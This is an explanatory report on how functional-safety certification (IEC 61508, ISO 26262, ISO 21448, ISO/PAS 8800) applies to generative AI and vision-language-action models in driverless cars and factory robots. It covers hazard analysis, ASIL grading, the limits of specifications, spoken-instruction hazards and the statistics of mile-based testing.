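# Safety certification and generative AI in autonomous vehicles and industrial robots

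## What safety certification asks for, and where generative AI enters

In safety certification, the maker of a product shows that the product's risk of injuring people is low enough for sale and use. This report covers cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world, such as cars, industrial robots and aircraft. The rules for their software developed over several decades and assume that engineers decide what a program should do before they write it. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, does not fit that assumption. It is now used inside these machines to perceive, plan or move, and engineers also use it to draft requirements, code and tests when building them.

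No machine is free of risk, so certification needs a threshold for acceptable risk. The U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is considered safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context. That level differs between an airliner and a military aircraft, and engineers cannot set it alone.

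### Who grants certification

Safety certification requirements depend on the product and the country. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and sells them without prior approval. The regulator can then buy cars, test them and order recalls. The European Union uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, based on tests and documents. Many other countries do the same under United Nations regulations.

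Factory robots sold in the European Union go through conformity assessment, the legal procedure that shows a product meets the rules before sale. The makers of most machines carry out this assessment themselves, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. For some higher-risk categories, the law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to take part. Aviation is stricter because an authority must certify each aircraft design.

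Technical standards are usually not laws, but authorities, courts and customers treat them as evidence of good practice, and private assessors issue certificates against them. The three that matter most here are IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems; ISO 26262, which adapts it to cars; and DO-178C, which covers software in aircraft. The aviation rules do not use IEC 61508 as their reference, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, but the working method is much the same.

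### The logic the standards share

All three standards deal with functional safety, which means protection against harm caused by faults in electrical, electronic or software parts. (A newer car standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.)

Engineers start by listing hazards, the ways in which a machine could hurt somebody. A robot that carries parts around a factory could roll over a foot, swing its arm into a face or drop a load. The engineers estimate how likely and how severe each event is. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, sets out the order of remedies that IEC 61508 recognises: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the middle step. It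 relies on safety functions, which keep a hazard from causing harm, for instance by stopping the robot when a person comes near. A safety function brings the machine to a safe state, a condition in which the risk is acceptable. Standing still is usually a safe state for a robot on a flat floor, but not for a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

Engineers then give each safety function an integrity level, a grade of required rigour based on the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Cars have ASIL A to D, and machinery has performance levels (PL) a to e. The letters for aircraft software run the opposite way, with A the strictest level and E the least strict. The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4. Under ISO 26262, engineers set the level by estimating how badly people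 could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm.

For the highest integrity levels, SIL 4 and level A in aviation, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite a dangerous failure rate in the range of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or about one failure in 114,155 years. Random hardware faults, such as a flipped memory bit, can be quantified this way. Software failures are mostly systematic, which means they have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and go away only when somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. ISO/IEC notes that attention moved from random failures to systematic ones as programmable systems spread. For software, therefore, a higher integrity level mainly means more demanding methods, such as stricter design rules, more reviews and more thorough tests.

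Engineers then turn each safety function into requirements. "The robot stops before it touches a person" becomes a detection range, a reaction time and a braking distance, then a set of software requirements, a design and finally code. Engineers often draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the work at the same height on the left. Links between the arms let a reviewer trace any piece of safety-related code to the requirement that justifies it, and any requirement to the test that would expose a failure to meet it. Under DO-178C, engineers also measure which code their requirement-based tests never execute, and they must account for that code.

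Somebody other than the designer checks the result. At low integrity levels this may be a colleague, but higher levels require a checker who is more independent of the project. In many industries the maker also assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a generative model arrives at an output

A generative model is trained to produce new text, images, code or actions. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes the two dominant techniques.

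A transformer, the architecture behind chatbots, works on a sequence cut into small pieces called tokens. For each token, it calculates how much weight to give every other token, then uses the result to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that its developers have added, in increasing amounts, to example data. To produce something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image or a path of movement remains.

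A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and language as input and outputs movements or a driving path. Alpamayo 2 Super, from the chip maker NVIDIA, combines the two techniques. A part with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) interprets video from up to seven cameras, any text and the car's recent motion, and a diffusion part with two billion parameters turns the resulting internal representation into a path for the car. The model can also write out reasons for the manoeuvre.

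Developers of such a model choose the data, the architecture and a measure of error, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of parameters to reduce that error. Nobody specifies what the model should do in each situation. ISO/IEC describes functions of this sort as "less specification-driven" and shaped more by the data. An engineer can point to the lines of conventional code that make a car yield to a pedestrian, but a VLA's behaviour is spread over its parameters, so a certifier cannot trace a requirement through specific lines of code to a test.

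A VLA's inputs are also open-ended. A conventional motor controller reads a few signals with known ranges, whereas a VLA receives whatever its cameras capture and whatever people say to it. The National Academies warn that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. That coverage is hard to define because, measured pixel by pixel, every camera image is far from every other. New inputs are also hard to detect with existing methods.

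Many programs also use sampling, choosing an output partly at random based on the probabilities a model computes, so the same scene can yield different paths on different runs. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues observe that a neural network can give the same output every time for the same input, unless the implementation uses internal random variables. Developers can switch off the randomness to make a test repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong, and a real camera never delivers exactly the same image twice.

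A wrong answer from a generative model also tends to look like a right one. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi describe a cooking robot whose language model concludes that a hot stove is off. A broken sensor often produces an impossible reading, which a simple range check can catch, but a path into a flooded underpass may be as smooth and drivable as the path around it. Older control methods also came with kinds of proof that generative models lack. Some route-planning algorithms, for example, are proven to find a route whenever one exists.

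The National Academies compare the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical software must reach, and call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures measure different things. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 wrong labels an hour. Nearly all of them would be harmless, because the next image corrects them or the object does not matter. How many lead to a dangerous movement depends on the rest of the machine. Even so, the gap is too large for the safety argument to rest on a model's accuracy alone.

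### Two machines as running examples

Two imagined machines will serve as test cases from here on.

One is a driverless car that carries passengers in a city. A VLA uses camera images to propose a path for the next few seconds, and a conventional controller steers and brakes to follow it. Nobody on board is expected to take over. The car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, is limited to certain districts, a top speed and no snow. This makes it Level 4 on the engineering society SAE's scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (driving anywhere).

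The other is a factory robot with a wheeled base and an arm. A worker says "take the empty bins to station four", and a VLA turns the sentence and the camera images into movements of the base and the arm. No fence separates the robot from the people who walk and work beside it.

Parts of both machines already exist. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had completed more than 20 million fully autonomous trips by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). It recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in April after several drove into standing water, and suspended freeway service in May. This record covers one company's system, which uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and cannot substitute for a record of VLAs.

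Robotaxis driven by a VLA are at an earlier stage. The Chinese carmaker XPeng built its first series-production robotaxi in May 2026. Its VLA 2.0 model uses cameras without lidar, and the company plans to start pilot operations in the second half of 2026, according to techAU's *XPENG's first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt has picked NVIDIA's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, but the project starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027. Another supplier, DeepRoute.ai, presented a VLA with 40 billion parameters in March 2026. The company's driving systems are in more than 250,000 cars, according to its press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026*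 (2026), but that figure is for its products as a whole, not for the new model.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In 2024 Jabbour and Janapa Reddi cited a diffusion planner that produced 2.5 paths a second, when autonomous vehicles typically need 20. XPeng now claims a response time under 80 milliseconds. Developers can gain speed through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super for this purpose, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. The small model that runs in the car then needs its own evidence, because the published test results are for the large one.

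In factories, robots with learned control do narrow jobs. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* reports that a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved containers in a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen at 60 moves an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its picks and placements. At exactly 90%, it would fail six times an hour. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoid robots at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15.

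The rates drop sharply outside a known workplace. The robot maker Figure says its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without its data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The general manager of a Chinese sewing-robot company told Xinhua that humanoids are "still at the learning stage" and cannot run a whole production flow without people (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

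The imagined robot is therefore somewhat ahead of documented practice. At a Dongfeng car plant in Liuzhou, 11 humanoids set off for their stations at an instructor's command, but they practise in a 200-square-metre training area before they join the production lines, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*. The factory figures come largely from companies with an interest in them, and they count finished tasks, whereas a certifier would want to know how often a robot came too close to a person and what it did then.

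### Three uses of AI that certification must separate

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling a machine that conventional safety functions safeguard, and helping engineers design and develop safety functions. The report also gives an example of a finer classification, by "usage level", which the table applies to the car and the robot.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example |
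|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system; automatic decisions possible | A learned person detector that alone triggers the robot's protective stop |
| A2 | In the safety-related system; no automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic that reports a dirty sensor on the car |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts the code of the car's emergency braking |
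| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A language model that drafts the code of a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A VLA that steers the robot close to workers, so that the protective stop acts more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of strict separation | A voice assistant for passengers on an isolated computer |

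If a conventional scanner can always stop the robot in time, the robot's VLA belongs at level C, and the safety argument can rest largely on the scanner. The car is harder to classify because it relies on its ordinary path to stay away from cyclists and oncoming traffic, and a late emergency stop cannot always make up for a bad path. The car's VLA is therefore at level A1, which has the strictest requirements, unless another system can prevent the harm on its own.

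Those demands are still unsettled. ISO/IEC states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is informative, not binding, but a binding series, TS 22440, is being developed. The notice for its first part, *Artificial intelligence* from the German standards body DIN, keeps the three uses but adds verification to the last, so AI may now help to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For cars, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain general requirements, was only a preliminary work item in March 2026.

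### Three principles behind the procedures

The detailed rules are in flux, so it helps to consider their purpose. In *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) name three principles that they consider established in certification and threatened by generative AI.

- Human responsibility: each decision that engineers take, at any point in the life of the system, "must be traceable to a human responsible".
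- Independent eyes: "experts not involved in the design" verify and validate the system at every stage.
- Human-first: systems that collaborate with people must consider "not only critical system qualities but also broader ethical, legal, and societal concerns".

The paper is a five-page vision paper with no experiments, presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2026. Its authors selected the related work by hand and call their contribution "conceptual, methodological, and normative". They start from the premise that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents for safety-critical systems, and they end with a research agenda. They are mainly concerned with AI as a development tool, so applying their principles to a VLA inside a car or a robot extends their argument.

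Later in the paper, the authors reinterpret and reword each principle for generative AI. Under the human responsibility principle, language models should be "collaborators within certifiable workflows", not "autonomous developers without any human control". Under the independent eyes principle, assurance should become "an interactive, human-in-the-loop activity" rather than "a static, post hoc exercise". Under the human-first principle, ethical, legal and societal concerns belong in development and operations "from the outset". The same versions appear in *The Human-First Manifesto for Safe and Responsible CPS & GenAI Engineering* from Mälardalen University, which the authors released in December 2025.

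The second of these changes matters most. Under the original principle, people who were not involved in the design do the checking. The new version covers when and how they check but no longer mentions their independence. An expert who works with the designers and their AI tools every day will probably find errors sooner, but will also come to share the designers' assumptions, which separation was meant to prevent.

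Existing standards support the human-first principle less than the other two. TR 5469, following IEC 61508, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a robotaxi that avoids one neighbourhood or a factory robot that records everything workers say to it may cause no harm.

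## Hazards and requirements for a component without a full specification

Integrity levels come from a hazard analysis. Carmakers follow a procedure named hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 requires before engineers write any safety requirement. They describe the system and its functions, list the ways in which each function can go wrong, and combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur. A car that fails to brake is a nuisance in an empty car park and a deadly danger in front of a school. Each pairing of a malfunction with a situation is a hazardous event, and engineers grade it on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the classes:

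| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | not listed | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
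| 4 | not listed | High probability | not listed |

Engineers then look up the ASIL in a second table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM (quality management), which means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

### One ASIL for the driverless car

Suppose the VLA in the imagined car proposes a path through a pedestrian crossing the street. At 50 km/h the pedestrian may well die, so the severity is S3. People cross city streets all day, so the exposure is E4. Nobody on board is expected to take over, and the pedestrian has little chance of getting out of the way, so the controllability is C3. The sum is 10, which gives the event ASIL D.

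With an attentive driver who would normally brake in time, the same event would be rated C2 and the result would be ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore expect some systems to move to higher levels as automation increases. Engineers can also lower the level. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention reducing severity or exposure by restricting what the AI may do. If the car drove slowly enough that a pedestrian would probably survive, S3 would become S2 and the ASIL would drop to C.

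The grades are estimates, and a difference of one class changes the result by one letter. The grades for a pedestrian in a city street are easy to agree on. Exposure is much harder to estimate for rare situations, and hardly any data exist for spoken instructions.

### From the safety goal to software

Engineers set a safety goal for each hazardous event that receives an ASIL. Here the goal is "the car does not follow a path that hits a pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers refine the goal step by step into hardware and software requirements, each of which inherits the goal's ASIL.

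This works well for the brakes. If they act after half a second and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a car going 50 km/h travels about 7 metres before it starts to slow and about 14 metres while braking. The car therefore has to react while a pedestrian is still at least 21 metres away. The braking software has to deliver the assumed deceleration within half a second. A test engineer can check both figures with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

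The matching requirement for perception would be "report every pedestrian within 21 metres". Checking it requires a definition of what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, which Salay and Czarnecki try to give. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description misses a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden behind a van. Nearly all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but so are dustbins. Even the first description is hard to apply, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

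A VLA makes this worse, because it may have no separate component to which the requirement could apply. Risk assessment methods often assume that such a component exists. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which combines HARA with the corresponding security analysis, assumes a modular car with sensing, perception, planning and control, and concentrates on perception. The imagined car's VLA produces a path from images. Its developers could also train it to mark pedestrians, but a correct mark would not prove that the path accounts for the pedestrian.

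Rueß and Burton propose working backwards from the controller. Call the set of safe situations S. For a given controller, engineers calculate which inputs lead it to keep the car inside S, a condition known in computer science as the weakest precondition. The component in front of the controller then has to deliver such an input whenever the car starts from a situation in S:

x ∈ S ⇒ perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

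Rueß and Burton wrote this for a perception network, but the imagined car also has a conventional controller, so the same formula could apply to the VLA as a whole. From any safe situation, the VLA would have to propose only paths that the controller can follow without leaving S. A program can check this in a simulator, which records every simulated pedestrian's position, but on a real street the car has only its sensors to locate people. Rueß and Burton also concede that engineers still know very little about how to construct S systematically.

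### The argument that certification is impossible

These difficulties support an argument against certifying learned components under the existing rules:

1. Certification requires a complete specification of the software's safety-related behaviour.
2. A learned model has no specification, only training data and a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.
3. Therefore nobody can show that the model conforms.

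Salay and Czarnecki trace the need for a complete specification to the left arm of the V model, where engineers verify each refinement against the level above it. Rueß and Burton write that current certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before operation. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) says that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a complete specification, and concludes that nobody can fully verify perception.

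Only the safety requirements have to be complete. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a detector that draws a box around each object and labels it. If only the box matters for safety, the labels do not need the same rigour.

A complete specification would not guarantee safety either, because conformity is evidence of safety only to the extent that the specification is right. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) discusses mobile robots in an open work yard. If the engineers did not think of cyclists, a robot's evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for cyclists even though the robot follows its specification exactly.

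A learned model is trained with only data and a loss function. The training set cannot replace a specification because it is finite, while a specification covers every input of a given kind. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are often under-represented in the data because they are rare, and that the data can become less representative as the world changes. Rueß and Burton point out that training does not guarantee the right answer even on the training examples.

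Salay and Czarnecki propose supplementing the data with partial specifications, which are formal constraints that every pair of input and output must satisfy. One useful kind is the invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. Formally, F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the learned function, I is an input and g is the change. For the car, g could change the colour of a pedestrian's coat. The equivariant is more general and requires a particular change in the input to produce a particular change in the output, g′, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). If an image shifts to the right, the boxes around its objects must shift by the same amount. Engineers can use such constraints to select training data, shape the loss function, test the finished model and check its outputs on the road.

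Constraints of this kind also have limits. Rueß and Burton define a network as resilient at an input if small changes to that input leave the output the same or similar, and as globally resilient if this holds for all inputs. A network that answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" would be useless if it were globally resilient in the strict sense, because a chain of tiny changes connects any picture of a pedestrian to a picture of an empty road, and the network would have to give the same answer to both. Engineers therefore have to say where the answer may change, which again raises the question of what counts as a pedestrian.

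Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and calculated what share of the verification and testing methods remains usable without a specification, counting highly recommended methods double.

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

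They did not score the case closest to a VLA, in which both are missing. The figures also depend on their judgement of which methods still apply, and refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which the 2018 edition replaced. Because the figures count methods, they do not measure how dangerous a model is.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are difficult to apply to a robot that uses a learned model. Adler and Klaes explain that functional safety standards prescribe methods for each SIL and each development step, but a learned model is developed in different steps. A committee could write new tables of methods for AI. These methods should be as effective as the old ones, but the standards do not specify how effective the old ones are. The numerical targets do not help because engineers apply them only to random hardware faults.

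The argument succeeds against the rules as written, at least for perception, but it does not rule out certifying some learned components under other rules. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended relaxing the requirement of a complete specification for functions that need perception. A year later Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing it with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write and a specification of the data. They also proposed that, before using machine learning, engineers check whether they can specify the requirement completely. If they can, they must program it instead. For example, "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely because lidar or radar can measure whether something is there. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian, although it will stop for some harmless objects too.

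### Did human-written software ever have a complete specification?

Defenders of learned components can reply, largely correctly, that nobody ever wrote a complete definition of a pedestrian for conventional software either. Rueß and Burton attribute incomplete specifications to the task rather than to machine learning. A programmer who writes a pedestrian detector by hand must also account for people in wheelchairs and people who are partly hidden.

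Even without a full specification, a programmer produces code that others can read. A reviewer can object to a rule that requires two visible legs because everyone knows what people look like. Salay and Czarnecki make this point about inspecting a pedestrian classifier, and their figures support it. An implementation that nobody can interpret rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, even when a specification exists. Losing readable code therefore hinders verification more than lacking a specification does.

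The reply is also weaker for a VLA than for a perception network. In a modular car, engineers usually program the planning, so rules such as "stop before the line at a red light" exist as code. A VLA replaces that code too, so its developers give up those specifications.

### What SOTIF adds

If a VLA steers towards a pedestrian because the model is not good enough for the scene, nothing has malfunctioned, so the case falls under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the system's specification or performance. An incomplete specification is thus a source of danger that engineers have to find and reduce, but it does not rule out approval from the start.

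The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | Area 2: a pedestrian in front of a low sun that dazzles the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd scene that nobody tried and the car would handle | Area 3: a dangerous combination that nobody thought of |

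Engineers work to shrink the two unsafe areas. Verification concentrates on area 2 and validation on area 3 (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). Engineers look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness. For area 2, they can improve the car or exclude those circumstances from its ODD. For area 3, they must search, in simulation and on the road, for scenarios that nobody has written down.

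Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash involving a car in automated mode and a white truck, which stood against a bright sky at an unlucky height and angle. Engineers knew about white trucks and about bright skies, but the combination was in area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) until the accident moved it to area 2 (known hazardous scenarios). Nobody can count the scenarios that remain in area 3, and Rueß and Burton find it unclear how a developer would know when they had collected enough scenarios. The section on testing covers the measured limits of driving models.

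Carmakers must also set acceptance criteria for how much risk may remain, and monitor the cars in the field after the sale, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example target. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 200 kilometres a day would average one event every five days, so whether the target is strict enough depends heavily on what counts as an undesired event.

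SOTIF also covers components that HARA classes as QM. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a parallel road for the motorway, it offers the feature in the wrong place, and the car may leave its lane and collide with another vehicle. HARA rates this event S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and result in QM, since the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because it bases that decision on severity and controllability and does not consider exposure. A company that supplies driving systems constructed the example, but the same reasoning applies to any component that engineers have classed as QM.

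### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data and training

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to build a learned component. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for that purpose in December 2024, as a complement to the two standards. Under it, developers start an assurance argument, write AI safety requirements, manage the data, develop the model, verify and validate it, and monitor it in operation, returning to earlier steps when they find a problem. They need new approval before putting a modified model back into use.

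Abbaspour and colleagues describe a life cycle for datasets that includes requirements, design, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers must link each AI safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, and vice versa. For example, if a car must recognise wheelchair users at night, developers must be able to identify the data requirement that covers this case. They then carry out a safety analysis of the model to find errors and their causes. The results can lead them to change the model's design, the data or the requirements.

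This comes close to what Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018. Developers can still trace each requirement, but to data and test results instead of lines of code. The method suits data that developers collect for a purpose. However, a VLA often starts from a language model that another company trained on internet text and images, and no carmaker wrote requirements for that data. The carmaker can specify the driving data it adds, but will struggle to show what the model had already learned.

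Abbaspour and colleagues also work through an example, the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD, and derive nine requirements, each with something to measure. For instance, if the component's confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. One requirement shows how hard it is to choose the numbers. It sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. The component computes its score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, a 1% error rate means 1,800 errors in that time, so the limit of one error makes the 99% minimum redundant.

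The example is a proof of concept, and its task is easy to check. The car is either inside the permitted area or outside it, and a map shows which. Many different paths through traffic can be acceptable, so "99% correct" has no obvious meaning for a VLA.

Hodge and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 states what developers must achieve but not how. The document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers machine learning in general without detailing specific methods such as deep neural networks, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, whose team includes an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, consider it difficult to justify a car controlled by a single learned model by standards alone, because validated standards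 for it are lacking.

Carmakers still have to use the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800, because no newer edition of either has appeared. ISO registered a revision of ISO 21448 in October 2025, and it reached the working draft stage in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 but lists two preliminary projects for a successor as abandoned. The work may continue in the planned series *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

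### Hazards from spoken instructions

Whether an instruction to a VLA is safe depends on the scene. "Pull over here" is reasonable beside an empty kerb but dangerous when a cyclist is riding along it. An engineer can therefore classify only combinations of an instruction and a scene as safe or dangerous, not instructions alone.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, extended HARA to deal with this. They analysed SimLingo, a camera-based driving VLA that runs in the CARLA simulator. They listed five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving scenarios, such as standing at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. For each scenario, they worked out what happens if a function fails, and graded severity, exposure and controllability as usual. They also added "safe events", which describe what the car should do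 when an instruction is harmless. They used the results in the safety case's argument patterns for accepting and rejecting instructions.

The nine scenarios are too coarse to determine whether an instruction is safe. "Turn left" at an intersection may be safe at one moment and fatal two seconds later, even though both moments fall under the same scenario. A finer list would separate them, but it would soon have to include everything that can happen at an intersection, which would again require a complete specification.

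Safe events also receive no risk grade, although refusing an instruction can hurt people. Yu and colleagues want the car to accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, if a passenger says "stop, there is smoke in here" and the car drives on, its refusal creates a hazardous event. A HARA for instructions should grade the risk of wrongly refusing an instruction as well as wrongly obeying one.

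The exposure class is also hard to assign. Engineers can estimate how often a car meets a pedestrian, but they have hardly any operating data from robotaxis that take free-form instructions, so they have to guess how often a passenger will demand a turn at the wrong moment. For a hazardous event rated S3 and C3, guessing E4 instead of E2 raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D.

The safety of an instruction to a factory robot also depends on the situation. "Take the empty bins to station four" is harmless if the bins are empty and the way is clear, but dangerous if one bin still holds heavy castings or a worker is leaning on the stack. A protective scanner would stop the robot before it ran into somebody, but would not detect that a bin is too heavy and about to fall. The robot may also act on a "go ahead" that one worker meant for another. It can usually stand still and ask, which a car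 in moving traffic cannot do, but standing still does not help a worker whose hand is caught under the robot's arm and who is shouting at it to move up.

The draft second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers part of this. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a maker can easily foresee an impatient passenger saying "just go". It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It also excludes deliberate attempts to manipulate a machine through what it hears or sees, leaving such cybersecurity threats to other rules.

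Developers can reduce the problem by limiting what an instruction can trigger. The language model would then only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "pull over at the next permitted place" or "carry a bin to a station", and conventional software would check the conditions for each one. Engineers can specify and test those checks, but they lose some of the flexibility for which they chose a VLA. Part of the problem remains, because the robot still has to determine from its cameras whether the bins are empty.

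## What testing can and cannot show

Engineers can test a car by driving it and counting the crashes, even when they cannot write down everything it should do. Months of driving are enough to measure how often it has minor crashes, but measuring how often it kills someone takes an enormous number of miles because even human drivers rarely kill anyone.

### How many miles without a death

Let λ be the average number of fatal crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently of one another and λ never changes, the probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

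P(no fatal crash in n miles) = e^(−λn)

After n miles without one, engineers want to know how high λ could still be. They usually take the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so they can be 95% confident that

λ ≤ 3/n

In 2025, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the country's road safety regulator. At that rate, a fleet has to drive about 272 million miles without a death before its operator can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than average human driving. A hundred cars travelling at 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. It was 252 million miles at the 2024 rate of 1.19, and it would be 294 million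 at the rate of 1.02 that FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports for the first half of 2026. The rate for all of 2026 may be higher, because it often rises towards winter. In 2014 it went from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

One fatal crash raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 272 million to about 431 million miles. A safe car can also fail the test by bad luck. A car half as deadly as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 272 million miles without a death.

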